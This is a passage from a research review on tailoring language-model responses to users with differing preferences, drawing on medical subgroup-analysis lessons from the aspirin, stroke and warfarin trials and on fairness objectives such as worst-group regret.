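where an empty sum counts as zero. As d grows, the expected value of this estimate approaches the person's true lead exponentially fast. In the example, the average over many users correctly favours B once each person has answered 12 times.

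In general, the number of repeats required grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two options' average scores. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. But even a few repeats may be hard to get. They note that a large dataset from LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had fewer than three votes per user. The theory also assumes that a person's answers are independent, which is implausible when someone compares the same two texts repeatedly.

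*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that even two comparisons from the same person allow an approximate correction to DPO. If every user type answers every comparison, a developer can learn the best single policy exactly, but only by discarding the comparisons on which the types disagree. The paper proves that no training objective of this kind can use the discarded data and still guarantee reaching that policy. Training separate reward models avoids discarding data but takes more compute.

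Response times could replace some of the repeats, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the drift–diffusion model, a standard psychological account of quick choices, someone with a lead of 4 takes about half as long on average as someone who is indifferent. If choices split 50–50, fast choices would therefore suggest two opposed camps, and slow choices would suggest indifference. This is less promising for long responses, because reading two 300-word answers takes a couple of minutes, and differences in reading speed could easily hide a few seconds' difference in decision time. Response times also can't be used to place a new user in a camp before that user has made a choice.

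Another approach models differences in how strongly people prefer a response, without trying to find types. Ordinary DPO uses the same β for every comparison. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) learns a distribution of values for β, which raised one small model's overall score by 11.2 points. But β is always positive, so people in this model can differ only in how strongly they prefer a response, not in which response they prefer, and the model can't represent a crossing effect.

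### Users unlike the rest

Sharing data can pull predictions for an unusual user towards the majority's preferences. With partial pooling, this pull weakens as the user's own data accumulate, but with a fixed set of shared components it may never disappear. If every prototype in a mixture scores direct answers above step-by-step ones, so does every weighted average of them. The model will then make the wrong prediction for a user who prefers step-by-step answers, however many comparisons that user provides. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't generalise to users outside the range of its prototypes, and suggest adding new prototypes over time.

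Pulling estimates toward the average hurt performance on new types of simulated student. Puech and colleagues tested two methods that learn the average student's preferences and start each new student from there. On eight new types of student, each method removed 23% of excess regret, while a system that learned each student from scratch removed 30%. Their own method removed 48%, largely because it also learns how widely students vary around the average. When they replaced this spread with a single narrow type, excess regret rose by 9–30%.

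Evidence from real people is harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues report that their method correctly predicted only about 38% of choices for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, which is worse than guessing. But each user had only about three conversations for testing, so chance could explain much of this. If everyone had ten test comparisons and the model was 65% accurate for every user, the lowest-scoring tenth would still score about 37%. Imai and colleagues averaged over larger groups, which reduces this problem, and found that ordinary DPO tended to fit preferences less well for education groups with few annotators.

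People with unusual tastes don't necessarily do better with a policy learned only from their own data, because they have no more data than anyone else. In the robot experiments, the worst-off 30% of users were more satisfied when users were grouped into three or five clusters than when each had an individual policy. A better safeguard is to use shared information only where it improves predictions. Puech and colleagues' system has two learners, one that starts from what it learned about earlier students and one that starts from scratch. The system uses the first to choose answers only while it has predicted past students' choices better than the second.

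In a simulated population with no shared tastes, removing this check led to 13% more excess regret than learning each user alone. With the check, the system did about as well as learning each user alone. However, the check averages over all past students, so it can favour sharing even when the shared information misleads the system about a few of them.

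## What happened when medicine tried to learn treatment rules from trials?

Many of the subgroup findings and treatment rules that researchers drew from randomised trials failed on new patients. This happened even though researchers know each patient's probability of receiving each treatment, random assignment removes confounding, and death is a clearer outcome than a user's rating. A developer who learns a response policy from user ratings faces the same problem with noisier outcomes.

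### Twenty groups and no true differences

Suppose a treatment has no effect on anyone, and researchers test it separately in 20 groups of patients. Each test has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" result. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

| Groups tested | Chance of at least one false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

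The size of the apparent effect is misleading too. Suppose response styles A and B each satisfy half the users in every group, and we collect 100 verdicts on each style from each of 20 groups. The standard error of the difference within a group is 7 percentage points. B will lead by 13 points on average in the group where it looks best, although the true difference is zero. Giving that group style B because of that lead would be subgroup overfitting.

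A treatment that works can likewise look harmful in one group. If B is truly better by 5 points in every group, the group where it looks worst will appear to do about 8 points worse with B.

Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 brings the chance of any false finding back to about 5%, but each group then needs nearly twice as many people for the same power. The correction also covers only the tests the analyst counts, and a flexible learning method may search through thousands of possible groups.

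### Aspirin and star signs

The best-known demonstration comes from ISIS-2, a trial that gave more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks either aspirin or a placebo for a month. Aspirin clearly saved lives. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, describes how the analysts then divided the patients by star sign, picked the signs with the least promising results and combined them.

| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
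|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| The other ten signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the editors of the *Lancet* asked for a table of subgroups from an aspirin trial, and the researchers agreed on condition that its first line compared star signs. Aspirin seemed useless for people born under Libra or Gemini, but it seemed to halve mortality among Capricorns.

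An ordinary test of whether aspirin works differently under these two signs gives a p-value of about 0.002. That would look convincing if somebody had proposed the split in advance, but the analysts chose this pair from the 66 possible pairs of the 12 signs after seeing the results.

Evidence as weak as this astrological finding can mislead doctors for years when it concerns a plausible characteristic. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes how a 1978 study suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke. Only 179 of the study's 585 patients were women. The US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for this purpose in men only, and did not include women until 1998.

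Peto recommends estimating the effect in each subgroup mainly from the trial's overall result, with little weight on the subgroup's own result. This is a form of partial pooling, and it seems to contradict Manski's view that planners make too little use of personal characteristics.

The disagreement is largely about crossing effects, where the better treatment changes from group to group. Manski's maximum-regret criterion guards against populations with such effects, however rare those populations are. Peto's advice works better if a treatment that helps on average seldom harms a recognisable group. This is plausible for aspirin after a heart attack but less plausible for response styles, because a novice and an expert may want opposite things.

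### Seventeen methods and two stroke trials

In *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) tested whether modern methods avoid these mistakes. They applied 17 methods to the International Stroke Trial (19,435 patients) and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial (21,106 patients), which both tested aspirin within 48 hours of a suspected stroke. The methods ranged from logistic regression to neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each method estimated a conditional effect for every patient from characteristics such as age, sex, blood pressure and the delay before treatment.

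The researchers trained each method on a random two-thirds of a trial's patients and tested it on the rest, repeating this with up to 1,000 different splits. They also trained on European patients and tested on everyone else, trained on one trial and tested on the other, and merged the two trials.

Since nobody can observe the effect on a single patient, Chen and colleagues used several measures that compare groups or pairs of patients. One of them, the c-for-benefit, works as follows:

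1. Match each patient who received aspirin with one who didn't but had a similar predicted effect.
2. Record a benefit if only the untreated patient had a bad outcome, a harm if only the treated patient did, and no effect if their outcomes were the same.
3. Take two of these pairs with different results, and check whether the model predicted more benefit for the pair that did better.

The c-for-benefit is the share of such comparisons that the model gets right, so random guessing scores 0.5. Even a perfect model usually scores well below 1, because chance affects every patient's outcome. In the two-style example, a system given every user's type and the exact effects would score only about 0.55.

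A second measure, the calibration score, sorts patients into groups by predicted effect and compares each group's average prediction with the actual difference in outcomes between its treated and untreated members. A perfect model scores 1, a model that predicts the average effect for everyone scores 0, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0.

The table gives results for some of the methods on the International Stroke Trial, where the outcome was death or dependency after six months.

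| Method | c-for-benefit, training data | c-for-benefit, test data | Calibration score, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random forests for treated and untreated patients | 0.972 | 0.491 | −5.86 |
| Doubly robust learner with random forests | 0.849 | 0.496 | −5.36 |
| Separate logistic regressions | 0.541 | 0.502 | −1.70 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.05 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 | −0.01 |
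| X-learner with Bayesian trees | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.43 |

The first method went from almost perfect to slightly worse than guessing. It trains one forest on treated patients and another on untreated ones, then subtracts one prediction from the other. Each forest partly memorises the outcomes of its own patients. If a treated patient died, the first forest predicts a high risk with aspirin, so the method estimates that aspirin harms this kind of patient. That estimate fits the training data only because the forest was trained on that patient's outcome.

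On the test data, this method's calibration errors were nearly seven times as large as those from predicting the average effect for everyone. Of the 16 methods with a calibration score, 14 scored below zero on the test data.

The doubly robust learner did hardly any better. Double robustness guards against bias, but the problem here was noise.

Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 methods performed reliably. The X-learner, which first predicts outcomes under each treatment and then models the effects those predictions imply, did almost as well on the test data as in training. But with that many methods and several measures, one method is likely to look good by chance.

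Training on one trial and testing on the other produced the same gap in both directions. The methods had already failed on randomly chosen patients from the same trial, so differences between Chinese patients and the rest can't be the main reason. Even simple models accurately predicted who would die or become dependent, but this prognostic information doesn't show whom aspirin helps.

### Was there anything to find?

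Aspirin may work about equally well for everyone who has had a stroke, in which case no method could have found real differences. Its average benefit is small, at about 13 fewer patients dead or dependent in every 1,000. Chen and colleagues partly accept that the effect may be uniform. They cite suggestive evidence that aspirin affects men and women differently, but this is weak support given the earlier mistake about aspirin and women. They still argue that a method is dangerous if it reports differences where none exist.

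The test data were too few to settle whether aspirin's effect varies between patients. If the International Stroke Trial's test patients are split into two halves by predicted effect, the estimated effect in each half has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, which is larger than aspirin's average benefit of 1.3 points. The study is therefore strong evidence against the models' estimates but only weak evidence that aspirin's effect is the same for everyone.

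Chen and colleagues helped separate these two possibilities by simulating trials that resembled the real ones but in which they knew each patient's true treatment effect. When effects depended on recorded characteristics and the model had the right form, logistic regression and a few other methods estimated them accurately. Random forests did poorly. Checks that compared training and test data correctly distinguished the methods that did well from those that did badly. When the recorded characteristics had almost no influence on the effect, the methods failed.

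So the methods can work, and the checks can show when they do. In the real trials even logistic regression failed, which means that the effects hardly varied with the recorded characteristics, that they varied in a way the model could not represent, or that the differences were too small to detect. An analyst with only the trial data can't tell which, but the safest policy in each case is to treat everyone the same way. If aspirin helps everyone equally, a rule that withholds it from the half of patients with the worst predictions loses half of the benefit, so six to seven fewer patients in every 1,000 are helped.

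### Predictions that failed in other trials

The stroke study had plenty of patients, but there may have been no differences in their response to treatment to find. In schizophrenia, patients' outcomes clearly differ, and the difficulty was making predictions that held from one trial to the next. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, used data on 1,513 patients from five trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict who would be in remission after four weeks. The 217 predictors included symptoms, blood tests and psychiatric history.

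They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on patients in remission and its accuracy on patients not in remission. Random guessing scores 0.50.

| Where they tested the model | Average balanced accuracy | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| On the patients used to train it | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| On held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| On a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
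| On the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Testing on held-out patients from the same trial reveals overfitting, but those patients share the training patients' clinics, recruitment methods and treatment protocol. The drop from 0.60 to 0.54 suggests that the models had also learned patterns specific to one trial. Chekroud and colleagues mention several possible causes: patients may differ too much between trials, outcomes may depend on the setting, and the data lacked potentially important information about patients' social circumstances.

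In *The path toward generalizable clinical prediction models*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) reply that 217 predictors were too many for 1,513 patients. They used 33 predictors and 4,634 patients from 18 trials, which raised the number of patients per predictor from 7 to 140, and reached an accuracy of 0.64 on trials not used to train the models. Their explanation of the cause is convincing, and their result shows that the first study had not found a permanent limit, although 0.64 is still modest.

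Both studies predict outcomes, not treatment effects, so even a very accurate model of this kind might not help a doctor choose between drugs.

### Patients with no clearly better option

Some methods for learning treatment rules allow a third answer besides "treat" and "don't treat". In *Assessment of a Precision Medicine Analysis of a Behavioral Counseling Strategy*, Kahkoska, Lawson and colleagues (2019) reanalysed data from 216 of the 258 adolescents with type 1 diabetes in the FLEX trial, which compared counselling with usual care. Counselling had not improved average blood sugar control after 18 months, and they looked for groups that did benefit.

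| Outcome | Counselling better | Usual care better | No predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar control | 25.0% | 26.4% | 48.6% |
| Quality of life | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Weight | 20.4% | 16.7% | 63.0% |
| Composite of all three | 42.1% | 57.9% | 0% |

"No predicted difference" may mean that the options are equivalent for these patients or that the data are too noisy to show which is better. In both cases there is no reason to tailor treatment. A developer could likewise give the pooled policy's response to any user for whom the evidence is unclear.

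The rules' estimated gains were small for the separate outcomes. For blood sugar control, on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule was 0.011 better than giving everyone counselling, with a confidence interval that included zero. For the composite, on a scale from 0 to 3, the estimated gain was more than 1 over giving everyone either counselling or usual care. Yet the patients this rule assigned to counselling did not differ significantly in any recorded characteristic from those it assigned to usual care. Kahkoska and colleagues learned and evaluated the rules on the same participants and had no other data for validation, so subgroup overfitting is a likely explanation for the large gain.

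A larger study of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, also found no clearly better option for many patients. In *From trial data to personalized medicine*, Rudrapatna, Ravindranath and colleagues (2025) combined data from 15 trials, covering 5,703 patients, and predicted how each patient would respond to three classes of drug. For 55% of patients, no class was clearly better. A group of 139 patients, most of them women over 50, appeared to do much better on a class that most guidelines do not recommend trying first. The model predicted that half of this group would respond to it, compared with 3% on the most popular class.

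The researchers repeated the analysis ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the patients each time, and found the group every time. These repeats are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two of the training sets shared eight-ninths of their patients. A chance pattern in the full data would probably appear in most of them too. Rudrapatna and colleagues propose a better test, a new trial with 250 patients on each drug.

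### Rules that passed a test

At least one system for tailoring treatment, PETRUSHKA, has passed such a test. This web-based tool helps doctors and patients choose an antidepressant. According to ConsultantLive's *PETRUSHKA tool improves antidepressant persistence MDD*, it ranks the drugs using symptoms, other illnesses, treatment history and the side effects the patient most wants to avoid. *A decision support system to personalize antidepressant treatment* describes the trial, which randomly assigned 540 adults with depression in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the tool or to usual care.

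HMP Global Learning Network's *Decision Tool Reduces Antidepressant Dropout in Major Depressive Disorder* reports that 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their treatment after eight weeks, compared with 27% in the other group. Symptoms of depression and anxiety had also improved more in the PETRUSHKA group after 24 weeks. The University of Oxford's *Digital tool personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026) calls this the first demonstration that a clinical prediction tool for mental health is effective.

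The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from statistical predictions and how much from asking patients what they wanted. Psychiatric Times (2026) contrasts the tool with attempts to personalise depression treatment through biomarkers, brain imaging and genetics, whose results other researchers have largely failed to reproduce. Asking patients what they want may well be the more reliable part, and a chatbot can do it easily.

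The comparison was also with usual care, in which doctors already choose among several drugs. The trial therefore doesn't measure the gain over giving everyone the best single antidepressant, which is the medical equivalent of the best pooled policy.

Other rules have succeeded on data from a second trial. Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that used data from 162 trials to predict who benefits from a treatment. One example concerns the target blood oxygen level for patients on ventilators. Earlier trials had found no average difference between higher and lower targets, but a model trained on one trial predicted which patients would do better with each, and the prediction held in another trial. This crossing effect had cancelled out in the averages, and anyone who followed Peto's advice strictly would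 have missed it.

The same review shows that such findings often depend on the analyst. Two teams applied causal forests to data from the same two blood pressure trials, and only one found that effects differed between patients. Two analyses of a blood thinner trial disagreed in the same way.

### The safeguards medicine adopted

The oldest safeguard is to name a few subgroups before seeing the results. Peto suggests naming only one, with a good prior reason for choosing it and a prediction of which patients will benefit more. For example, researchers who tested clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks said in advance that they expected earlier treatment to work better. Peto warns that analysing several "secondary" subgroups can still give importantly wrong answers, even when the protocol lists them. Prespecification also can't cover subgroups that researchers didn't think of beforehand.

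Risk-based modelling combines many patient characteristics into one, the predicted risk of a bad outcome. *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) statement (2020)*, written by an expert panel, recommends this method whenever a trial finds an overall effect, as Selby and colleagues explain. The analyst first predicts each patient's risk, preferably with a model from outside the trial, then groups patients by risk and compares the treatments within each group. This replaces a search through dozens of subgroups with one well-justified comparison.

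Patients at higher risk usually have more to gain from treatment. Hoogland, IntHout and colleagues (2021), in *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials*, give an example in which a treatment has the same relative effect on everyone, lowering the log odds of a bad outcome by 1. It cuts a risk of 50% to 27%, a gain of 23 percentage points, but cuts a risk of 27% to 12%, a gain of only 15 points.

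But both patients gain, so this difference matters only if the treatment has a cost or a side effect. Selby and colleagues describe a trial in which the drug apixaban prevented blood clots in cancer patients overall, but the two-thirds at lowest risk gained nothing and had more bleeding. For language models, risk-based modelling could help a developer decide who should receive something that uses a lot of resources, such as a long tutoring session. It is much less useful for choosing between two styles that use the same resources, where only a crossing effect justifies tailoring.

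Selby and colleagues judged 20 of 23 claimed differences in how patients responded to be credible when they came from risk models, but only 10 of 31 when they came from models that estimate effects directly (effect models). The comparison somewhat favours risk models, because analyses score better on their criteria if they test few characteristics and have prior support, as risk models do by design. Still, researchers typically considered 17 characteristics when building an effect model, often with little prior evidence. Of 12 effect models built on trials with no overall effect, 11 led to claims that some patients responded differently, and they found only three of these credible.

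Held-out data address the problem more directly. In *A Machine-Learning Approach for Estimating Subgroup- and Individual-Level Treatment Effects*, Sadique, Grieve and colleagues (2022) recommend finding subgroups in one part of the data and estimating their effects in another, because using the same data for both produces spurious findings. Splitting the data leaves fewer patients for each step. The schizophrenia results show why data from another trial are better still. Nine of the ten credible effect models in Selby and colleagues' review had passed an external test.

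External validation also removes most of the multiple-testing problem. No matter how many groups the analyst searched in the first dataset, they need only one test in the second, which checks whether the patients with the larger predicted benefit really benefit more.

The most direct safeguard is to test the rule itself in a randomised trial, as was done in PETRUSHKA and in trials of warfarin dosing and mobile-health prompts. A developer would fix the tailored policy in advance, then randomly assign new users to it or to the best pooled policy. In the two-style example, detecting the difference between satisfaction rates of 0.69 and 0.66 with 80% power takes about 7,600 users.

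A developer can do this with far fewer users than a medical trial would need, because the developer can see beforehand where the two policies would respond differently. In the example, both policies give the majority the same style, so ratings from those users add only noise to the comparison. Randomising only the minority users reduces the number needed to the 334 calculated earlier.

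## How should a policy treat groups that are small or poorly represented?

A policy can make no difference on average and still harm a group that is poorly represented in its data. This seems to have happened with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much can cause dangerous bleeding, and too little leaves the patient unprotected. The right daily dose ranges from under 1 mg to over 10 mg. Genes explain much of this variation, so researchers hoped a genetic test would help doctors choose the first doses.

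The COAG trial tested this idea in the United States. In *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing*, Kimmel, French and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 1,015 patients to one of two dosing algorithms for their first five days of treatment. Both algorithms used clinical information, and one also used variants of two genes, CYP2C9 and VKORC1. The main outcome was the share of time over the first four weeks that a patient's clotting measure was in the safe range.

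| Patients | Gene-guided | Clinical only | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45.2% | 45.4% | −0.2 points (p = 0.91) |
| Black | 35.2% | 43.5% | −8.3 points (p = 0.01) |
| Others | 48.8% | 46.1% | +2.8 points (p = 0.15) |

About 27% of the patients were Black. Their loss almost exactly cancelled the apparent gain for everyone else, since 0.27 × (−8.3) + 0.73 × 2.8 = −0.2.

Kimmel and colleagues accept that the difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the evidence for it is much better than for most subgroup findings. The p-value is 0.003, race was one of only three extra subgroup analyses in the protocol, and the researchers had predicted a difference. Three years earlier, *Statistical design of personalized medicine interventions* (French, Joo and colleagues, 2010) explained that the trial would randomise African American patients separately, partly because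 dosing algorithms were less accurate for them.

### The missing variants

Padmanabhan, du Toit and Dominiczak (2023), in *Cardiovascular precision medicine*, blame the choice of variants. The COAG researchers tested for CYP2C9 variants \*2 and \*3, which slow the breakdown of warfarin and are common in Europeans, but not for \*5, \*6, \*8 and \*11, which have a similar effect and occur almost exclusively in people of African ancestry. About 15% of patients of African ancestry carry one of these untested variants. More than 40% carry another, rs12777823, which calls for a dose 15–30% lower. The algorithm could therefore classify carriers as normal and recommend too much warfarin. The trial data fit this explanation, because Black patients in the gene-guided group were more likely to exceed the safe range.

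The algorithms already took race into account, but a racial label is a poor substitute for the missing variants. *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress* (Fahmi, Elewa and El Jilany, 2022) gives the formula for one widely used algorithm, which lowers the predicted dose for every African American patient by about 9%. This uniform correction can't distinguish carriers from non-carriers. A response policy has the same problem if it has a user's group label but no information about which members of the group need a different answer.

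Two other large trials favoured gene-guided dosing, but their patients were mostly white.

| Trial | White patients | Comparison | Outcome | Gene-guided | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-PACT | Nearly 99% | Standard doses | Time in the safe range | 67.4% | 60.3% |
| GIFT | 91% | Clinical algorithm | Patients with an adverse event | 10.8% | 14.7% |

EU-PACT gave its comparison group a standard three-day loading regimen (Pirmohamed, Burnside and colleagues, 2013, *A randomized trial of genotype-guided dosing of warfarin*), so part of the seven-point gain may come from the clinical information in the gene-guided algorithm. GIFT avoided this problem by giving its comparison group clinical dosing, which was probably better than ordinary practice, according to MDedge's *Genetically guided warfarin dosing can lower AE risk*. GIFT counted major bleeding, clots, death and very high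 clotting measures as adverse events, and The Hospitalist's *Questions of practicality remain* reports that the very high clotting measures accounted for most of the difference.

Neither trial's average could have shown the harm seen in COAG. If 1% of patients lost 8.3 points, the overall average would fall by less than 0.1 points. The American College of Cardiology's *European Pharmacogenetics of Anticoagulant Therapy–Warfarin* (2014) warns that EU-PACT's results may not apply to other ethnic groups.

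The data used to develop dosing algorithms were similarly unbalanced. Asiimwe and Pirmohamed (2022), in *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics*, counted 191 studies that developed gene-based algorithms. Black people made up at least 5% of the participants in only 24% of these studies. Algorithms from all-white samples explained a median of 51% of the variation in dose, compared with 34% for those from all-Black samples. This suggests that researchers need to measure the right variables as well as recruit more Black patients.

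One remedy is to use a tailored rule only where it seems to help. If doctors had used gene-guided dosing for everyone except Black patients, COAG's estimates imply an average gain of about 2 points, although the 2.8-point gain among the other patients, on which that figure is based, may be noise. A better remedy is to test for the missing variants. Padmanabhan and colleagues report that one set of guidelines now requires this for patients of African ancestry, while the US Food and Drug Administration's recommendations still cover only the original variants.

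### Four objectives for a policy that can't tell groups apart

If a developer can't find or use the missing information, one policy has to serve groups with different needs. Suppose the system in the two-style example doesn't know users' types and gives each user style B with probability q. The value for each group is then

majority: 0.70 − 0.10q

minority: 0.50 + 0.15q

The best q depends on the objective. Vₖ(π) is the value of policy π to group k, pₖ is the group's share of users, and Vₖ* is the highest value any available policy can give that group.

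| Objective | Formula | Users given B | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average value | max Σₖ pₖVₖ(π) | 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Highest worst-group value | max minₖ Vₖ(π) | 80% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Lowest worst-group regret | min maxₖ [Vₖ* − Vₖ(π)] | 60% | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The fourth objective is to choose the fairest policy on the Pareto frontier, the set of policies from which no group can gain without another losing. Here every value of q is on the frontier, because raising q always helps the minority and hurts the majority, so the choice depends entirely on the definition of fairness. Equal satisfaction requires giving 80% of users style B, and equal regret requires 60%. If fairness means that both groups gain equally compared with giving everyone style A, the share is 0%.

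The tailored policy is better than all of these compromises, giving the majority 0.70 and the minority 0.65. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* (Mo, Qi and Liu, 2020) shows that such a policy stays best whatever the mix of people. The choice of objective matters when the policy class is too restricted to include the tailored policy, or when we can't learn from the data what each person needs.

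Average value gives little weight to a small group, so a low average regret can hide a large loss for its members. Worst-group objectives avoid this by ignoring group size, but that can lead to a large total loss among other users. If the minority were 1% of users, maximising the worst-group value would still mean giving style B to 80% of all users. Compared with giving everyone style A, the minority would gain the equivalent of 1.2 satisfied users per 1,000 users overall, while the majority would lose 79. A developer might accept that loss to prevent serious harm, but probably not to improve the style of an answer.

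### Value or regret

Maximising worst-group value and minimising worst-group regret lead to different policies when some groups are harder to satisfy than others. Suppose the minority's satisfaction is 0.30 with style A and 0.35 with style B, while the majority's figures remain 0.70 and 0.60. The minority is worse off under any policy, so maximising the worst group's value means giving everyone B. Compared with giving everyone A, this lowers the majority's satisfaction by 0.10 and raises the minority's by 0.05. Minimising worst-group regret gives B to only a third of users, which leaves each group about 0.03 below its best.

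Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, point out that if one group has a high error rate that no model can avoid, training for the worst group's error may optimise for that group alone. They therefore propose finding the best achievable result for each group, then minimising the largest regret, which is a group's shortfall from its best achievable result.

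This shortfall also limits regret when the mix of groups changes. The regret in a mixed population can't exceed the average of the groups' regrets, because no policy can serve a group better than that group's own best policy. In the original two-style example, the policy that gives B to 60% of users is at most 0.06 below the best policy for any mix of the two types.

On COAG's figures, clinical dosing for everyone maximises the worst group's time in the safe range. Minimising worst-group regret would instead use gene-guided dosing for a randomly chosen quarter of patients, because that leaves Black patients and other patients, as groups, each about 2.1 points below their better option. Few doctors would accept such a rule, especially as the other patients' gain from gene-guided dosing may not be real.

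The comparisons used to train language models don't fix the absolute level of a group's scores, so an arbitrary constant can decide which group appears to be worst off. Regret is the difference between two scores from the same group, which cancels the constant. But a one-point difference may still not matter equally to all groups.

The argument for comparing groups by value rather than regret is moral. Regret measures how much a different available policy could help each group, so it gives no extra weight to groups that are badly off to begin with. A group whose best achievable satisfaction is 0.35 has a regret of only 0.02 when it gets 0.33, yet it may still have the strongest claim to improvement.

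### When equality makes everyone worse off

Suppose the developer creates a third style, C, that satisfies 80% of the majority and 70% of the minority. Both groups prefer it to A and B. A rule that requires equal satisfaction forbids giving C to everyone, because the groups' satisfaction would differ by 10 percentage points. The best policy that meets the rule gives C to a third of users and B to the rest, which satisfies 67% of each group. Compared with giving everyone C, this lowers satisfaction by 13 percentage points in the majority and 3 in the minority.

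Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, designed their method to avoid such results. They rule out any policy that could be improved for one group without making another worse off, then choose the fairest of the rest. In this example, giving everyone C is the only policy left.

The paper's example is a treatment that helps two groups but is available to only a limited share of people. If unfairness is the difference between the groups' average gains, treating nobody is perfectly fair. The paper's method rules out treating nobody because doing so would waste treatment that could help someone. It uses the full supply and divides it so that the gains are as equal as possible.

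The method finds the frontier by maximising a weighted average of the two groups' values, αV₁ + (1 − α)V₂, for many weights α between 0 and 1. In the original two-style example, the best policy switches from A to B when the minority's weight passes 0.4, and at exactly 0.4 every mixture of the two is equally good. The planner doesn't have to choose the weights in advance, because the method selects them by minimising unfairness. With more data, the estimated frontier approaches the true one at the usual 1/√n rate.

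The method can also comply with a legal ban on using a characteristic such as race. But the planner must still define unfairness, and as the earlier example shows, that definition can determine the whole policy. The method's strongest guarantee is that pursuing equality won't make every group worse off.

### Worst-group training for language models

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the worst-group value objective to language models. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, describe three steps:

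1. Divide the annotators into groups, using a clustering method if their groups are unknown.
2. Train a separate reward model, rₖ, on each group's comparisons.
3. Train one policy to maximise minₖ E[rₖ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), so that training focuses on the group with the lowest average reward.

The weakness is in the second step. The bound on a group's reward error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, so for a group with 1% of the data, the bound is about ten times as large as it would be with all the data. The third step trains the policy to satisfy this poor estimate of what the group wants. When Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, the minority needed about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority.

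Their alternative keeps the worst-group objective but builds the groups' reward models from shared features, much as Park and colleagues do for individual users. They tested it on film reviews and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the maths test, the majority mostly valued short answers and the minority mostly valued guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score.

| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared features | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared features |
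|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

With the true rewards instead of estimates, the minority would have scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths. Sharing brings its scores closer to these when the minority is very small. On maths, separate reward models do better once the minority supplies 15% of the data, as expected if sharing pulls the minority's estimates towards the majority's preferences. But the groups are simulated, and the results are erratic enough that differences of a few hundredths mean little. For example, MaxMin's maths score is lower when the minority supplies 5% of the data than when it supplies 1%.

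Mukherjee and colleagues give an error bound for every group, however small, that shrinks as the total amount of data grows. Taken literally, this implies that a group could supply only one comparison and enough comparisons from other people would still reveal how it weighs the shared features. That can't be right in general, and it conflicts with the lower bound that Park and colleagues proved for individual users. The experiments are better evidence for sharing than this bound is.

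### Users with rare preferences

Personalised reward models can predict different choices for different users, so they should not have to compromise between users' preferences. But Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *PAFO* that these models are still less accurate for users whose preferences are rare.

A user's support rate measures how rare their preferences are. On Personal-LLM, with 100 simulated users, it is how often the other users agree with that user's choices. An ordinary pooled reward model was 7.7 points less accurate for users whose support rate was 10 points lower. The gap was still 5.2 points with Li and colleagues' method, which learns an embedding for each user. Two other personalised methods were less accurate for the minority than the pooled model.

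Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which averages over all comparisons. Common preferences make up more of the data and push the model in a consistent direction, so it can learn a rare preference badly even when it has the capacity to represent it.

Their method, PAFO, has three stages:

1. Train a personalised reward model on everyone's data. This model serves the majority well.
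2. Train copies of it further on the data of each minority group to create specialists.
3. Train a single model on everyone's data to match, for each comparison, the prediction of the model for that user's group, while also predicting the user's actual choice.

The final model needs a user's history and embedding but not a group label. The second dataset, DSP, has 500 simulated users who each prefer one of five response styles. In both datasets, the minority is 15% of users.

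| Training method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
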